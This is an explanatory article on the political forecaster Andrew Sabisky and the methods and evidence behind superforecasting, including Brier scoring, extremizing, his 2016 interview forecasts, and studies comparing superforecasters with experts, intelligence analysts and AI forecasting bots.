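# Andrew Sabisky on forecasting method and superforecasting

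## Who Andrew Sabisky is and how superforecasting works

Andrew Sabisky is a British forecaster, someone who puts numerical probabilities on political events and is scored once the outcomes are known. Laura McInerney's *Andrew Sabisky, political forecaster* profiled him for the newspaper Schools Week in July 2016. He was 24, had recently done postgraduate work in educational psychology, and spent his time making predictions on a public forecasting website. In February 2020 he worked briefly as a contractor at 10 Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, on what Woodcock's *This isn’t the end for Dominic Cummings’ Whitehall shake-up* called an "as-yet-unnamed project". He resigned that month amid an outcry over his past comments on race and eugenics. By February 2026, when he gave a long list of dated probabilities on a podcast, he was described as a superforecaster and an analyst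 at the consultancy Bismarck Analysis.

No complete list of Andrew Sabisky's forecasts, with dates and scores, appears to be public, and he has said little about how he arrives at his probabilities. Superforecasting is much better documented, because the term comes from an American research programme that published its methods and results. Strictly, a superforecaster is someone that programme, or the company that grew out of it, selected for top accuracy in scored forecasting. People also use the word loosely to describe themselves.

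### Three bodies called Good Judgment

The Good Judgment Project was a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania. It competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA paid five university teams to find the best way to get probabilities from a crowd and combine them, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a chapter by members of the project. Those members studied more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. The tournament had about 500 questions, each with a deadline, such as whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by September 30, 2011. Teams that missed IARPA's accuracy benchmarks dropped out, and after two years only Tetlock and Mellers's team remained, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters*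 (2021). AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the team's official forecasts consistently beat those of a control group, a plain average of ordinary forecasters, by more than 60%.

Good Judgment Open is a website where anyone can make scored forecasts and compare their accuracy with the crowd's. According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, it has more than 100,000 users. Sabisky was almost certainly forecasting there in 2016, since McInerney wrote that his "Good Judgment platform" was open to the public and that teachers could sign up their politics pupils.

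Good Judgment Inc, which Tetlock co-founded, sells forecasts by a network of nearly 200 professionals and treats "Superforecaster" as a registered trademark. A client brings a topic, and the company's staff turn it into a question precise enough to have a definite answer. The professionals then discuss the question on a private platform, and an algorithm combines their probabilities into one figure, which it updates daily.

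### Earning the title

Each year of the tournament, the researchers scored every volunteer, named the top 2% superforecasters and put them in teams of 10 to 15, who shared articles and corrected one another's mistakes. Mellers said in Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* that the effect was "like putting these people on steroids". Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* reports that Warren Hatch, a volunteer, noticed some of his better teammates had disappeared. After learning where they had gone, he copied their habits by forecasting more often, writing out his reasons and revising his numbers when news came in. He was invited to join them in the second year.

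Among thousands of volunteers, some will finish in the top 2% by chance, but if chance were the only cause, few would do so again the following year. AI Impacts, drawing on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between all forecasters' results in successive years was 0.65. That is strong evidence of a lasting difference between people, though about three in ten superforecasters lost the title within a year. The number of questions also matters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise anyone with the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, pose 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and only then pick the top 2%.

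Since the tournament ended, people have become superforecasters through Good Judgment Open. A commenter quotes the company's rules under the user Bayesian's prediction-market question, *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*. The company recruits candidates from the site each autumn, and they should have forecast on at least 100 questions, over any number of years. Besides accuracy, the company considers the quality of a person's forecasts and "other factors".

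Sabisky had not yet earned the title of superforecaster in July 2016, when McInerney described him as still "edging his way to becoming" one. The tournament had ended the year before, so he was not among the original project's superforecasters, and any title must have come later, from the company. In February 2020, the BBC's *Andrew Sabisky*, an explainer on superforecasting, reported that he "has described himself as a superforecaster". CNN's *Boris Johnson's adviser who voiced support for eugenics has resigned* (2020) used "self-described", and Dunn (2020), in *Better explanations translate into better predictions*, used "self-proclaimed".

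None of this shows that the claim was false. Reporters on a fast-moving political story may not have checked, and Sabisky had had four autumns since the interview in which to qualify. A statement from Good Judgment confirming or denying his status would settle the question, but none has come to light. In his resignation message, reproduced in The New European's *Andrew Sabisky resigns over eugenics remarks*, he made a related claim when he hoped that Downing Street would hire more people with "good geopolitical forecasting track records". A person can have such a record without the title, and can show it by publishing the forecasts. Sabisky was an active forecaster on a Good Judgment site by 2016 and has called himself a superforecaster since 2020 at the latest, but it has not been established whether Good Judgment ever called him one.

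### From a base rate to a probability

The BBC's explainer illustrates the Good Judgment method with a question about North Korea: will the country test a nuclear weapon in the next three months? One superforecaster began with history. North Korea had conducted a test every 30 months on average, and three months is a tenth of that, so the starting probability was 10%. (If tests arrived purely at random at that rate, the exact figure would be 9.5%, because two could fall in the same window. The difference is too small to matter.)

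This starting figure is the base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. Forecasters begin there because people give too much weight to the vivid details of a case. The project's data support this practice. Trained volunteers recorded which techniques they had used for each forecast. Forecasts tagged "comparison classes", another name for base-rate reasoning, had an average error score of 0.17, against 0.26 for the next-best tag. However, the volunteers chose their own tags and may have used comparison classes on easier questions.

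Base rates can also be unreliable. Ryan Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, notes that a North Korean missile test is a political decision and has no built-in frequency, unlike red hair in a population. A base rate also depends on the period chosen. Beck's example is American inflation early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, so the base rate could be about 20% or zero. Even the higher figure was a poor guide, because the pandemic had changed the conditions behind it. Beck would deviate far from the base rate only when conditions have changed that dramatically.

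The superforecaster's next step was to adjust. North Korea had been threatening to conduct a test, and for that reason the forecaster doubled the figure to 20%. Odds make it clear how much weight this puts on the threats. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, has this form:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

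Going from 1/9 to 1/4 means multiplying by 9/4, or 2.25, so the forecaster was treating threats as 2.25 times as likely when a test is coming as when it is not. Others can dispute that figure. If North Korea issues threats before 90% of its tests and in 40% of quiet periods, doubling the forecast from 10% to 20% is right. If it issues them in 80% of quiet periods, the multiplier falls to about 1.1 and the forecast should barely move from 10%.

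Forecasters keep updating until the question closes, and the passage of time is also evidence. If two months go by with no test, one month remains, and its base rate is one in thirty, or odds of 1 to 29. If the threats are unchanged and still multiply the odds by 2.25, the probability drops to about 7%. A forecaster who neglected to update would still be at 20%, which is too high. AI Impacts ranks making more predictions on the same question as the second-strongest correlate of accuracy, after past performance. Superforecasters mostly changed their estimates in small steps, with an occasional large one.

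### Combining several forecasts

Good Judgment does not rely on one person's number. The simplest way to combine several is to average them: forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% give 70%. The project's algorithm gave more weight to people with better records and to those who updated more often, and then it "extremized" the result, which means that it pushed the average away from 50% and towards 0 or 100%. A common formula for the push, where p is the average and a sets the strength, is

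pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. Equivalently, the formula squares the odds of 7 to 3, giving 49 to 9.

The argument for extremizing is that each forecaster knows only part of the story and hedges to allow for the rest. If three people lean towards yes for three different reasons, someone who knew all three reasons would be more confident than any of them, and a plain average misses this. If all three have read the same newspaper article, they share one reason and extremizing is unwarranted. The project therefore varied how strongly it extremized with the diversity and sophistication of the group. Whether extremizing helps in general is still disputed. One expert told AI Impacts that later data made its success in the tournament look like a fluke. It also did little for the superforecasters, whose individual forecasts were already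 almost as good as the algorithm's.

### Keeping score

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a forecast summed over all possible outcomes. For a yes/no question it comes to

2(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability of yes, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The 2 is there because the error counts once for yes and once for no. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Take the 20% forecast of a North Korean test. If no test occurs, the score is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. If one does, it is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. Saying 50% earns 0.5 whatever happens.

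Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose the true chance of a test is 20%. A forecaster who says 20% will average 0.32 over many such questions. One who says zero to look decisive will average 0.40, because the rare large penalties outweigh the frequent perfect scores.

The same arithmetic explains why people disagree about extremizing. A 70% forecast scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not; Honner (2023), in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*, works through the second case with a forecast of rain. Raising the forecast to 84% improves the good result to about 0.05 but worsens the bad one to about 1.43. The change improves the average score only if events of this kind happen more than about 77% of the time, meaning the group really was too timid.

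Timidity and overconfidence are failures of calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. The probabilities given by the project's superforecasters were off by an average of only one percentage point. Calibration is not enough by itself, since someone who answered 10% to every three-month question about North Korea might be perfectly calibrated and never give a warning. It also cannot be judged from a handful of forecasts, because if an event given a 20% chance happens, the forecast may have been wrong or this may be the one time in five.

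In a 2016 interview with McInerney, Sabisky explained how forecasts are scored and put his best Brier score at 0.22 and his score at the time at 0.3. He did not discuss base rates, odds or averaging. Scores like his are hard to interpret without knowing the questions, because some questions are much harder than others. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022), a review of nine forecasts about reopening after lockdown, rates anything below 0.1 as highly accurate and 0.2 to 0.6 as a "gray zone of uncertainty". The company's Superforecasters scored 0.007 on when New York City's schools would resume teaching in person, and 0.298 on when German football would let the public back into its stadiums.

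## The 2016 interview: his scores, his Brexit miss and his predictions

McInerney interviewed Sabisky in the days after Britain's vote on 23 June 2016 to leave the European Union. His score had worsened from a best of 0.22 to 0.3 after he failed to predict the result, and he was working to get back towards 0.2. He told her that a score of 0 was "god level", a "random dart-throwing chimp" would get around 0.5, and 2 was "maximum failure".

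### What a score of 0.22 is worth

Sabisky had the two ends of the scale right, but a dart-throwing chimp would score worse than the 0.5 he gave it. A forecaster gets 0.5 by answering 50% every time. A chimp whose darts picked probabilities at random between 0 and 100% would average about 0.67. If the board had only a yes half and a no half, and each dart counted as a forecast of 100%, the average would be 1. Still, 0.5 is the more useful benchmark, because a forecaster who cannot beat it would do better to answer 50% every time. In the second year of the Good Judgment Project's tournament, even odds on every question would have scored 0.53, according to AI Impacts. Some of those questions had more than two possible answers.

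A calibrated forecaster who always puts the probability c on the likelier answer has an average score of 2c(1 − c). This is 0.22 when c is about 87%, and 0.30 when c is about 82%. By this measure, Sabisky's worse score was still respectable.

Sabisky's score also looks respectable beside the tournament's results. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives average scores for different periods while a question was open. In the second year, superforecasters scored 0.25 in a question's first week, 0.19 in the middle two weeks and 0.07 in the last week. Volunteers who worked alone and had no training scored 0.46, 0.39 and 0.26. The best individual that year scored 0.14, and AI Impacts puts 0.32 at roughly the middle of the field. On these figures, Sabisky was close to superforecaster level before the referendum and about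 average after it.

The trouble is that he was answering different questions. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows why this matters. Suppose an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q. On Sabisky's scale the expected score is

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

Only the second term measures the forecaster's error. The first depends on how uncertain the event is, and is part of the expected score even for someone who knows p exactly. Aldous imagines a tournament of 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. A perfect forecaster would average about 0.34, which is worse than Sabisky's score after Brexit. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated perfect predictions for a medical example with much more predictable outcomes, and the typical score, converted to the same scale, was 0.11.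 The choice of questions alone can therefore change a perfect forecaster's score by more than 0.2, while being ten percentage points off on every question adds only 0.02.

People choose which questions to answer on Good Judgment Open. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that this rewards forecasters for avoiding hard ones. By their reasoning, a forecaster who wants to protect an average of 0.22 should skip every question where the true chance lies between about 13% and 87%. Any forecast between about 33% and 67% would make that average worse whatever happened. Nothing suggests that Sabisky picked his questions this way, but it can't be ruled out from his average alone. Mellers and her co-authors had the same problem with their volunteers, so they standardized scores within each question before comparing people. Good Judgment Open addresses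 it with a relative score that compares each forecaster with others on the same question, but Sabisky did not give McInerney one.

### How much one referendum could do

McInerney does not report what probability Sabisky gave to Brexit. The BBC reports that superforecasters collectively put the chance of a Leave vote at 23% in June 2016, and Western Independent's *Not so Superforecasting* (2016), a sceptical blog post, gives 24% as their final figure on polling day. Good Judgment Open's *Will a majority of voters in Britain's upcoming referendum elect to remain* (2016), which was open to the public, drew 1,740 forecasters, who ended at 25% for Leave.

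If Sabisky said 23%, his score on the question was 2 × 0.77², or 1.19. This makes it possible to estimate how many questions he had answered before. Suppose that n earlier questions averaged 0.22 and that Brexit then pulled the average up to 0.30:

(0.22n + 1.19) ÷ (n + 1) = 0.30

The solution is n ≈ 11. Even if he had been certain of Remain and received the worst possible score of 2, n would be only about 21. By contrast, after 200 questions at an average of 0.22, a score of 1.19 would have raised the average only to 0.225.

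The estimate assumes that 0.22 was his score just before the vote, but McInerney calls it only his best. If his score had already slipped to 0.26, the estimate doubles to 22 earlier questions. It also assumes that no other question went badly for him at the same time. Rounding matters too, since "0.3" could mean anything from 0.25 to 0.35. With a Brexit score of 1.19, that range allows between 6 and 31 earlier questions. With the most extreme values, a true average of 0.25 and a Brexit score of 2, the number rises to 58.

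Good Judgment Open's method of averaging complicates things further. The site gives each forecaster a Brier score for every day from their first forecast until the question closes, using their latest forecast until they change it, and then averages the daily scores. The Brexit question ran from 1 March to 22 June, and opinion moved a good deal over the campaign. Good Authority reported the superforecasters at 11% for Leave at one point, while Western Independent recalls a peak of about 40%. A forecaster who stayed at 11% throughout would have scored 1.58, which implies 16 earlier questions, while one who stayed at 40% would have scored 0.72, which implies 5.

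Sempere and Lawsen also describe a version of the site's scoring that multiplies a forecaster's score by the share of the time a question was open that their forecasts covered. This would shrink the penalty for starting late, and so reduce the calculated number of earlier questions. If long questions counted for more than short ones, the calculated number would be too low, because the Brexit question was open for 16 weeks.

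This evidence does not establish that the number was exactly 11, but what he said fits a record of a few dozen questions at most much better than a record of hundreds. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the average. If a perfect forecaster answered 11 questions with the same spread of probabilities as in Aldous's tournament, chance alone would typically shift the average by about 0.11 in either direction, more than Sabisky's total fall of 0.08. Even over 100 questions, a contestant in Aldous's simulations whose probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points beats one who is typically off by 15 only about three times in four.

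### Was 23% a bad forecast?

Events given a 23% chance should happen roughly one time in four, and the Leave vote may simply have been one of them. Reason (2016) made this point about the betting markets, which had also favoured Remain, but still found their performance troubling because the polls had been much closer. The Huffington Post had Remain ahead by half a percentage point, and with an ordinary polling error of two or three points, that lead puts Remain's chances not far above even. Western Independent suspected that the superforecasters, many of them presumably American, had relied on the received wisdom of the London media and discounted the polls too heavily after their failure at the 2015 general election.

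There was a respectable case for the lower figure, though. Good Authority cites a statistical model that gave Leave 28% at the time, based on how earlier referendums had turned out compared with their polls. Good Judgment teaches this kind of base-rate reasoning. In *What did you learn from the outcome of Britain's referendum* (2016), Good Judgment Open asked its users what the true probability of a Remain victory had been. Their collective answer was 80%, higher than the 75% they had forecast before the vote. When the Financial Times asked Tetlock about the miss, in an exchange that Western Independent quotes, he replied that superforecasters had a much longer record, on which they did measurably better than luck. This is the right defence, but only people with such a record can use it.

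Nearly everyone missed the referendum result, which matters more for judging Sabisky. The best relative scores on the question were about −1.07. Since nobody's own score can go below zero, the score they were compared with must have been at least about 1.07. If Sabisky's forecast was near the crowd's, he lost almost nothing relative to it. The worsening of his score from 0.22 to 0.3 is therefore poor evidence that he forecast worse than his peers, and better evidence that his record was short.

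### The undergraduates

McInerney warned that politics pupils who joined the site should not expect to do well. Sabisky, who she noted was 24, told her that a group of first-year undergraduates from Austin, Texas, had signed up and been "dreadful", and he credited "the wisdom of age".

Tetlock has seen something similar. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he discusses why Berkeley undergraduates forecast worse than dart-throwing chimps. Age may not be the reason. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people. The main predictors of accuracy were cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, time spent deliberating and frequent updating. Age was not among them, but the study could not have tested Sabisky's claim properly, because entrants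 needed a degree and their average age was 36. First-year students probably know less about politics, and students who sign up as a group may not put in much work. Both would make their forecasts worse, regardless of age. Training may also help students improve without waiting until they are older, since about 45 minutes of training in probability improved accuracy over a whole forecasting year in the tournament's randomized experiments.

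### A more specific question

When McInerney asked what his crystal ball showed for schools, Sabisky wanted a more specific question. Forecasting tournaments depend on specific questions. One of the Good Judgment Project's was whether Silvio Berlusconi would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office before 1 January 2012". It has a deadline and covers every way of leaving office, so people who disagree about Italian politics can still agree afterwards on the answer. "What will happen to schools?" is so vague that almost any reply could later pass for a success.

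McInerney tried again, asking whether grammar schools, the state schools that select pupils by an exam at about the age of 11, would be back within two years. David Cameron had announced that he would step down as prime minister, and she named Boris Johnson and Theresa May, who both favoured grammar schools, as the front-runners to succeed him. Sabisky expected Johnson to win, and said that in that case his "gut answer is no".

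He was wrong about Johnson, who withdrew from the contest on 30 June. May became prime minister on 13 July, and Johnson did not get the job until 2019. The prediction was clear enough to count as a miss, but nobody can say how bad a miss, because he gave no probability and a confident tone in an interview could fit either 60% or 90%. The prediction would have scored 0.72 at 60% and 1.62 at 90%.

The grammar-school forecast was conditional on Johnson winning, so his loss means it counts neither for Sabisky nor against him. Sabisky gave no answer for May, who became prime minister. In September 2016 her government proposed allowing new grammar schools, then dropped the plan after losing its majority in the 2017 election. A plain "no" for both candidates would probably have been correct, though even McInerney's improved question was open to dispute. England still had more than 160 grammar schools,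 so "return" presumably meant new ones, which the law had prohibited since 1998. In 2017 a grammar school in Kent opened a second site several miles away in Sevenoaks. The government treated it as an expansion of the existing school, while opponents called it a new school in all but name. A tournament question would have needed a rule, set in advance, for whether such a site counted as a new school.

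Sabisky answered "no" because he believed that Michael Gove, a former education secretary, would have power over education whoever became prime minister. Gove had championed academies, state schools that operate outside local-authority control, and Sabisky expected them to press ahead and make grammar schools irrelevant. "Power over education" could mean a job or merely influence, but the forecast seems wrong on either reading. Gove's own decision to run ended Johnson's campaign, and May dismissed him from the cabinet on 14 July. Grammar schools became government policy within two months. Sabisky's forecast about academies is harder to judge. Their number kept growing, but in October the government abandoned a planned bill to speed up conversions.

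He was more careful about the next education secretary. He said he did not have a clue who it would be, and that the question "would make for a very good forecasting tournament". He then predicted someone "non-descript and fairly bland", like the incumbent, Nicky Morgan. May chose Justine Greening, previously the international development secretary. The prediction can't be scored because blandness is a matter of opinion, though plenty of people would say he was right. He could have made a scorable forecast by listing five or six likely ministers with a probability for each, or by giving the chance that the job would go to someone already in the cabinet.

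Sabisky made two predictions that turned out to be wrong, about Johnson and about Gove, and none that can be scored as a success. He was speaking off the cuff in an interview, not competing in a forecasting tournament, and it was a very confused week in British politics. But he did not give a number even when he got the more specific question he had asked for.

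## The 2020 Downing Street dispute: do superforecasters beat experts?

Early in 2020 Dominic Cummings, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser, wrote a blog post inviting "weirdos and misfits with odd skills" to apply for jobs in Downing Street. Sabisky appears to have been the first to get one, according to The Irish Times' *Downing Street under fire over hiring of aide*. He worked there briefly as a contractor. In mid-February his past remarks came to light, and the BBC reported them in detail. In 2014 a commenter using his name had suggested on Cummings's website that compulsory contraception from puberty could stop unplanned pregnancies "creating a permanent underclass". A commenter with the same name had written elsewhere that racial differences in intelligence were significantly, even mostly, genetic. In his 2016 interview with McInerney, Sabisky had defended eugenics as "selecting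 'for' good things".

Labour demanded Sabisky's dismissal, and several Conservative MPs criticised his appointment. He resigned on the evening of Monday 17 February. He wrote that he had wanted to help the government and not be a distraction, that he was caught up in a "giant character assassination", and that there was no point in staying if he could not do the work properly. The Irish Times mentioned widespread reports that he had been ordered to leave.

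Downing Street would not explain how it had recruited Sabisky or give even basic details of his work, so nobody outside the government can check any forecasts he may have made for it. Officials also refused to discuss two other forecasters, Michael Story and Thomas Liptay, who had appeared with him in a photograph outside No 10 in January.

The next morning, reporters asked Cummings whether he regretted the hire. He told them to read Tetlock's book on superforecasting "instead of political pundits who don't know what they're talking about". His answer conflated three questions: whether superforecasting works, whether Sabisky was good at it, and whether being good at it qualifies someone to advise a prime minister.

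### Tetlock's reply

Tetlock gave Dunn his view in the New Statesman that Friday, and he was kinder to experts than Cummings had been. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported that experts' forecasts were unimpressive on average, but that some experts were much better than others. Many readers remembered only the average. Dunn gives the example of Michael Gove, who invoked the book during the Brexit campaign when he declared that Britain had had enough of experts. In the introduction to the 2017 edition, Tetlock complained that "know-nothings seized on that claim as proof that knowledge itself is somehow useless".

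Tetlock added that pundits also tell stories, argue about values and draw lessons from history, so it is a mistake to judge them on prediction alone. But he partly supported Cummings, saying that in his experience, more famous pundits are more reluctant to enter tournaments with public scores. Tetlock and Gardner explain in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that everyone expects a famous pundit to win, so the pundit has little to gain and a good chance of losing to ordinary people.

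Tetlock thought tournaments should interest leaders of any party because they allow politicians to check their advisers' records. "It's not just a Dom-thing or a Tory-thing," he said, and he could easily imagine a Labour government adopting tournaments. He thought it would be unfortunate if the public came to associate superforecasting with one political point of view.

### The experts in Tetlock's first study

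*Expert Political Judgment* describes a study that Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003, long before the word "superforecaster" was in use. He asked 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism about events inside and outside their own fields. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the number of predictions at more than 82,000, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) gives 28,000. Both figures are probably right. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, losing it or staying the same, and that the experts rated the likelihood of each. Three ratings for each of 28,000 questions would make about 84,000 predictions.

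As AI Impacts summarises the results, many of the experts did worse than chance, and all of them did worse than simple algorithms, such as one that predicted the recent past would continue. The experts Tetlock called "foxes", who drew on many small ideas and doubted their own powers of prediction, did better than those he called "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock was too hard on experts. The design does seem to make the dart-throwing chimp, which picks one of three answers at random, look better than it should. A question might offer GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Choosing these ranges already takes knowledge of economics, and an expert gets no credit for knowing that growth will not be 20%.

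The study can't show that superforecasters beat experts, because it included no superforecasters. Its main comparison was between specialists and people Tetlock called "dilettantes", who were experts with doctorates answering questions outside their own specialism. The two groups did about equally well, and both did far better than a group of undergraduates. So a good deal of knowledge helped, but specialising further added little. This gives little support for replacing specialists with people who know nothing about the subject.

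### The 30% advantage over intelligence analysts

The better evidence for Cummings's side comes from the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015. In its second year, the Good Judgment Project beat the official control group by 78% and rival university teams by 30% to 70%. (These percentages, and those below, are reductions in Brier score.) Within the project, teams of ordinary forecasters beat the plain crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. Combined, the figures from within the project put the superforecasters' error about 40% to 50% below the crowd's. That is a large advantage, but the crowd consisted of other volunteers, and the rival teams relied on crowds too. None of these results compares superforecasters with specialists.

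The comparison with professionals first appeared in November 2013, when David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. Tetlock has given a similar figure, "25 or 30 percent". People often repeat the claim as "superforecasters beat the CIA by 30%".

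The study usually cited for it, by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues, covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. It compared the most accurate of the Good Judgment Project's methods for combining forecasts with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts with access to classified information traded on the outcomes of events and the price of each trade served as the group's probability. The project's average score was 0.15 and the market's was 0.23, a 34.7% advantage for the project, since lower scores are better.

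The first problem with the popular version is that the winning forecasts came from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. The most careful examination of the claim is *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb (2022). They originally described the result as a win for superforecasters themselves, and corrected this after a reader objected. In *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirmed the mix of forecasters on behalf of Good Judgment, where both worked, and admitted that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. They said the company had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

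The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project ran its volunteers' forecasts through its extremizing algorithm, while the analysts had only a market, apparently one with little trading. Extremizing alone can substantially improve a group's score, even if nobody in the group learns anything new. Suppose that a group's average forecast is 80%, and that events of this kind happen 94% of the time. Squaring the odds moves the forecast to 94% and cuts the expected Brier score from 0.151 to 0.111, about 26%.

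Goldstein's data suggest that something like this happened. The project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they used a prediction market of their own, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Technicalities and colleagues therefore attribute part of the 34.7% to the algorithm. They suspect that applying it to the analysts' forecasts would have closed much of the gap, though nobody has tested this. There were other differences too. For instance, the volunteers received gift cards, and their rewards depended on the scoring rule that Goldstein used for the comparison, while the market rewarded analysts under a different rule.

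Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler argue indirectly that the superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts. They reason that the winning algorithm beat the analysts by 34.7% in one year, and that the project's superforecaster-only market was about as accurate as the algorithm the following year. This is reasonable, but it combines results from different years and different sets of questions.

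It is also unclear whether the analysts were acting as experts. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the Arb review, pointed out that intelligence analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions covered the whole world. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. Ruhl also cited experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret, so access to intercepts could make forecasts worse.

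A market of analysts may still have been better than what governments normally receive. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner compared the same market with traditional intelligence reports and judged the market significantly more accurate. To get probabilities from the reports, they had five analysts who had not written them estimate what they implied. Mandel (2019) disputed the result in *Too soon to tell*. The readers whose own forecasts were most accurate also drew the most accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98, so the scores given to the reports may have depended more on the readers' forecasting skill than on what the reports said.

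### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

Technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few studies that compared skilled generalists with specialists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%. The review took one person about two weeks, so it may have missed something. Warren Hatch, the former tournament volunteer who by then ran Good Judgment Inc, objected that most of the studies did not include the company's superforecasters, and said the best results come from using forecasters and experts together.

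In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison, a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate on these questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile.

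Despite the near-tie, the experts did better on four measures of AI progress. They had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both forecasts were bad, and would earn 1.91 and 1.67 respectively if scored as a yes/no question on the scale that Sabisky used.

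On climate technology the superforecasters came closer. Their median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the real cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, but the superforecasters did so by less. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts worse on AI and better on hydrogen. This may be because they start from base rates, which favour things going on much as before. If so, a government should be most wary of relying on generalists when a technology is breaking with its past, and of relying on specialists when they are enthusiasts for what they study.

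Individual participants of either kind failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's experts had also failed to beat simple algorithms twenty years earlier. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suited the algorithms. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile.

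AI systems are now serious competition for the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is effectively a draw, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot. Metaculus selected these professionals itself, so the result may not apply to Good Judgment's superforecasters.

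A second comparison does use superforecasters, but it relies on their old forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment objected to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*. The company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute had listed the same weakness among its caveats.

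### Whether Sabisky was good at it

Strong evidence shows that some people forecast much better than others, but it supports hiring Sabisky only if he was one of the better forecasters, and the public could not tell whether he was. His only published scores were the two averages he had given McInerney in 2016, which probably covered a few dozen questions at most. Cummings may have seen a fuller record, but he did not cite one and instead referred reporters to a book about other people.

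Tetlock's main argument for tournaments was that they let politicians see how accurate their advisers have been. Downing Street could have applied this to Sabisky by publishing his scores. Cummings was right that most pundits have no record of their accuracy, but as far as outsiders could tell, his recruit had little more of a record than they did.

Hiring a single forecaster also gives a government no way to combine many people's forecasts, which is how the Good Judgment Project got its best results. To copy the project, a government would recruit a large group, score everyone on the same questions and combine the forecasts of those who did best. Cummings may have intended something like this, given the two other forecasters in the photograph, but no plan was made public.

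### Whether accuracy qualifies someone to advise

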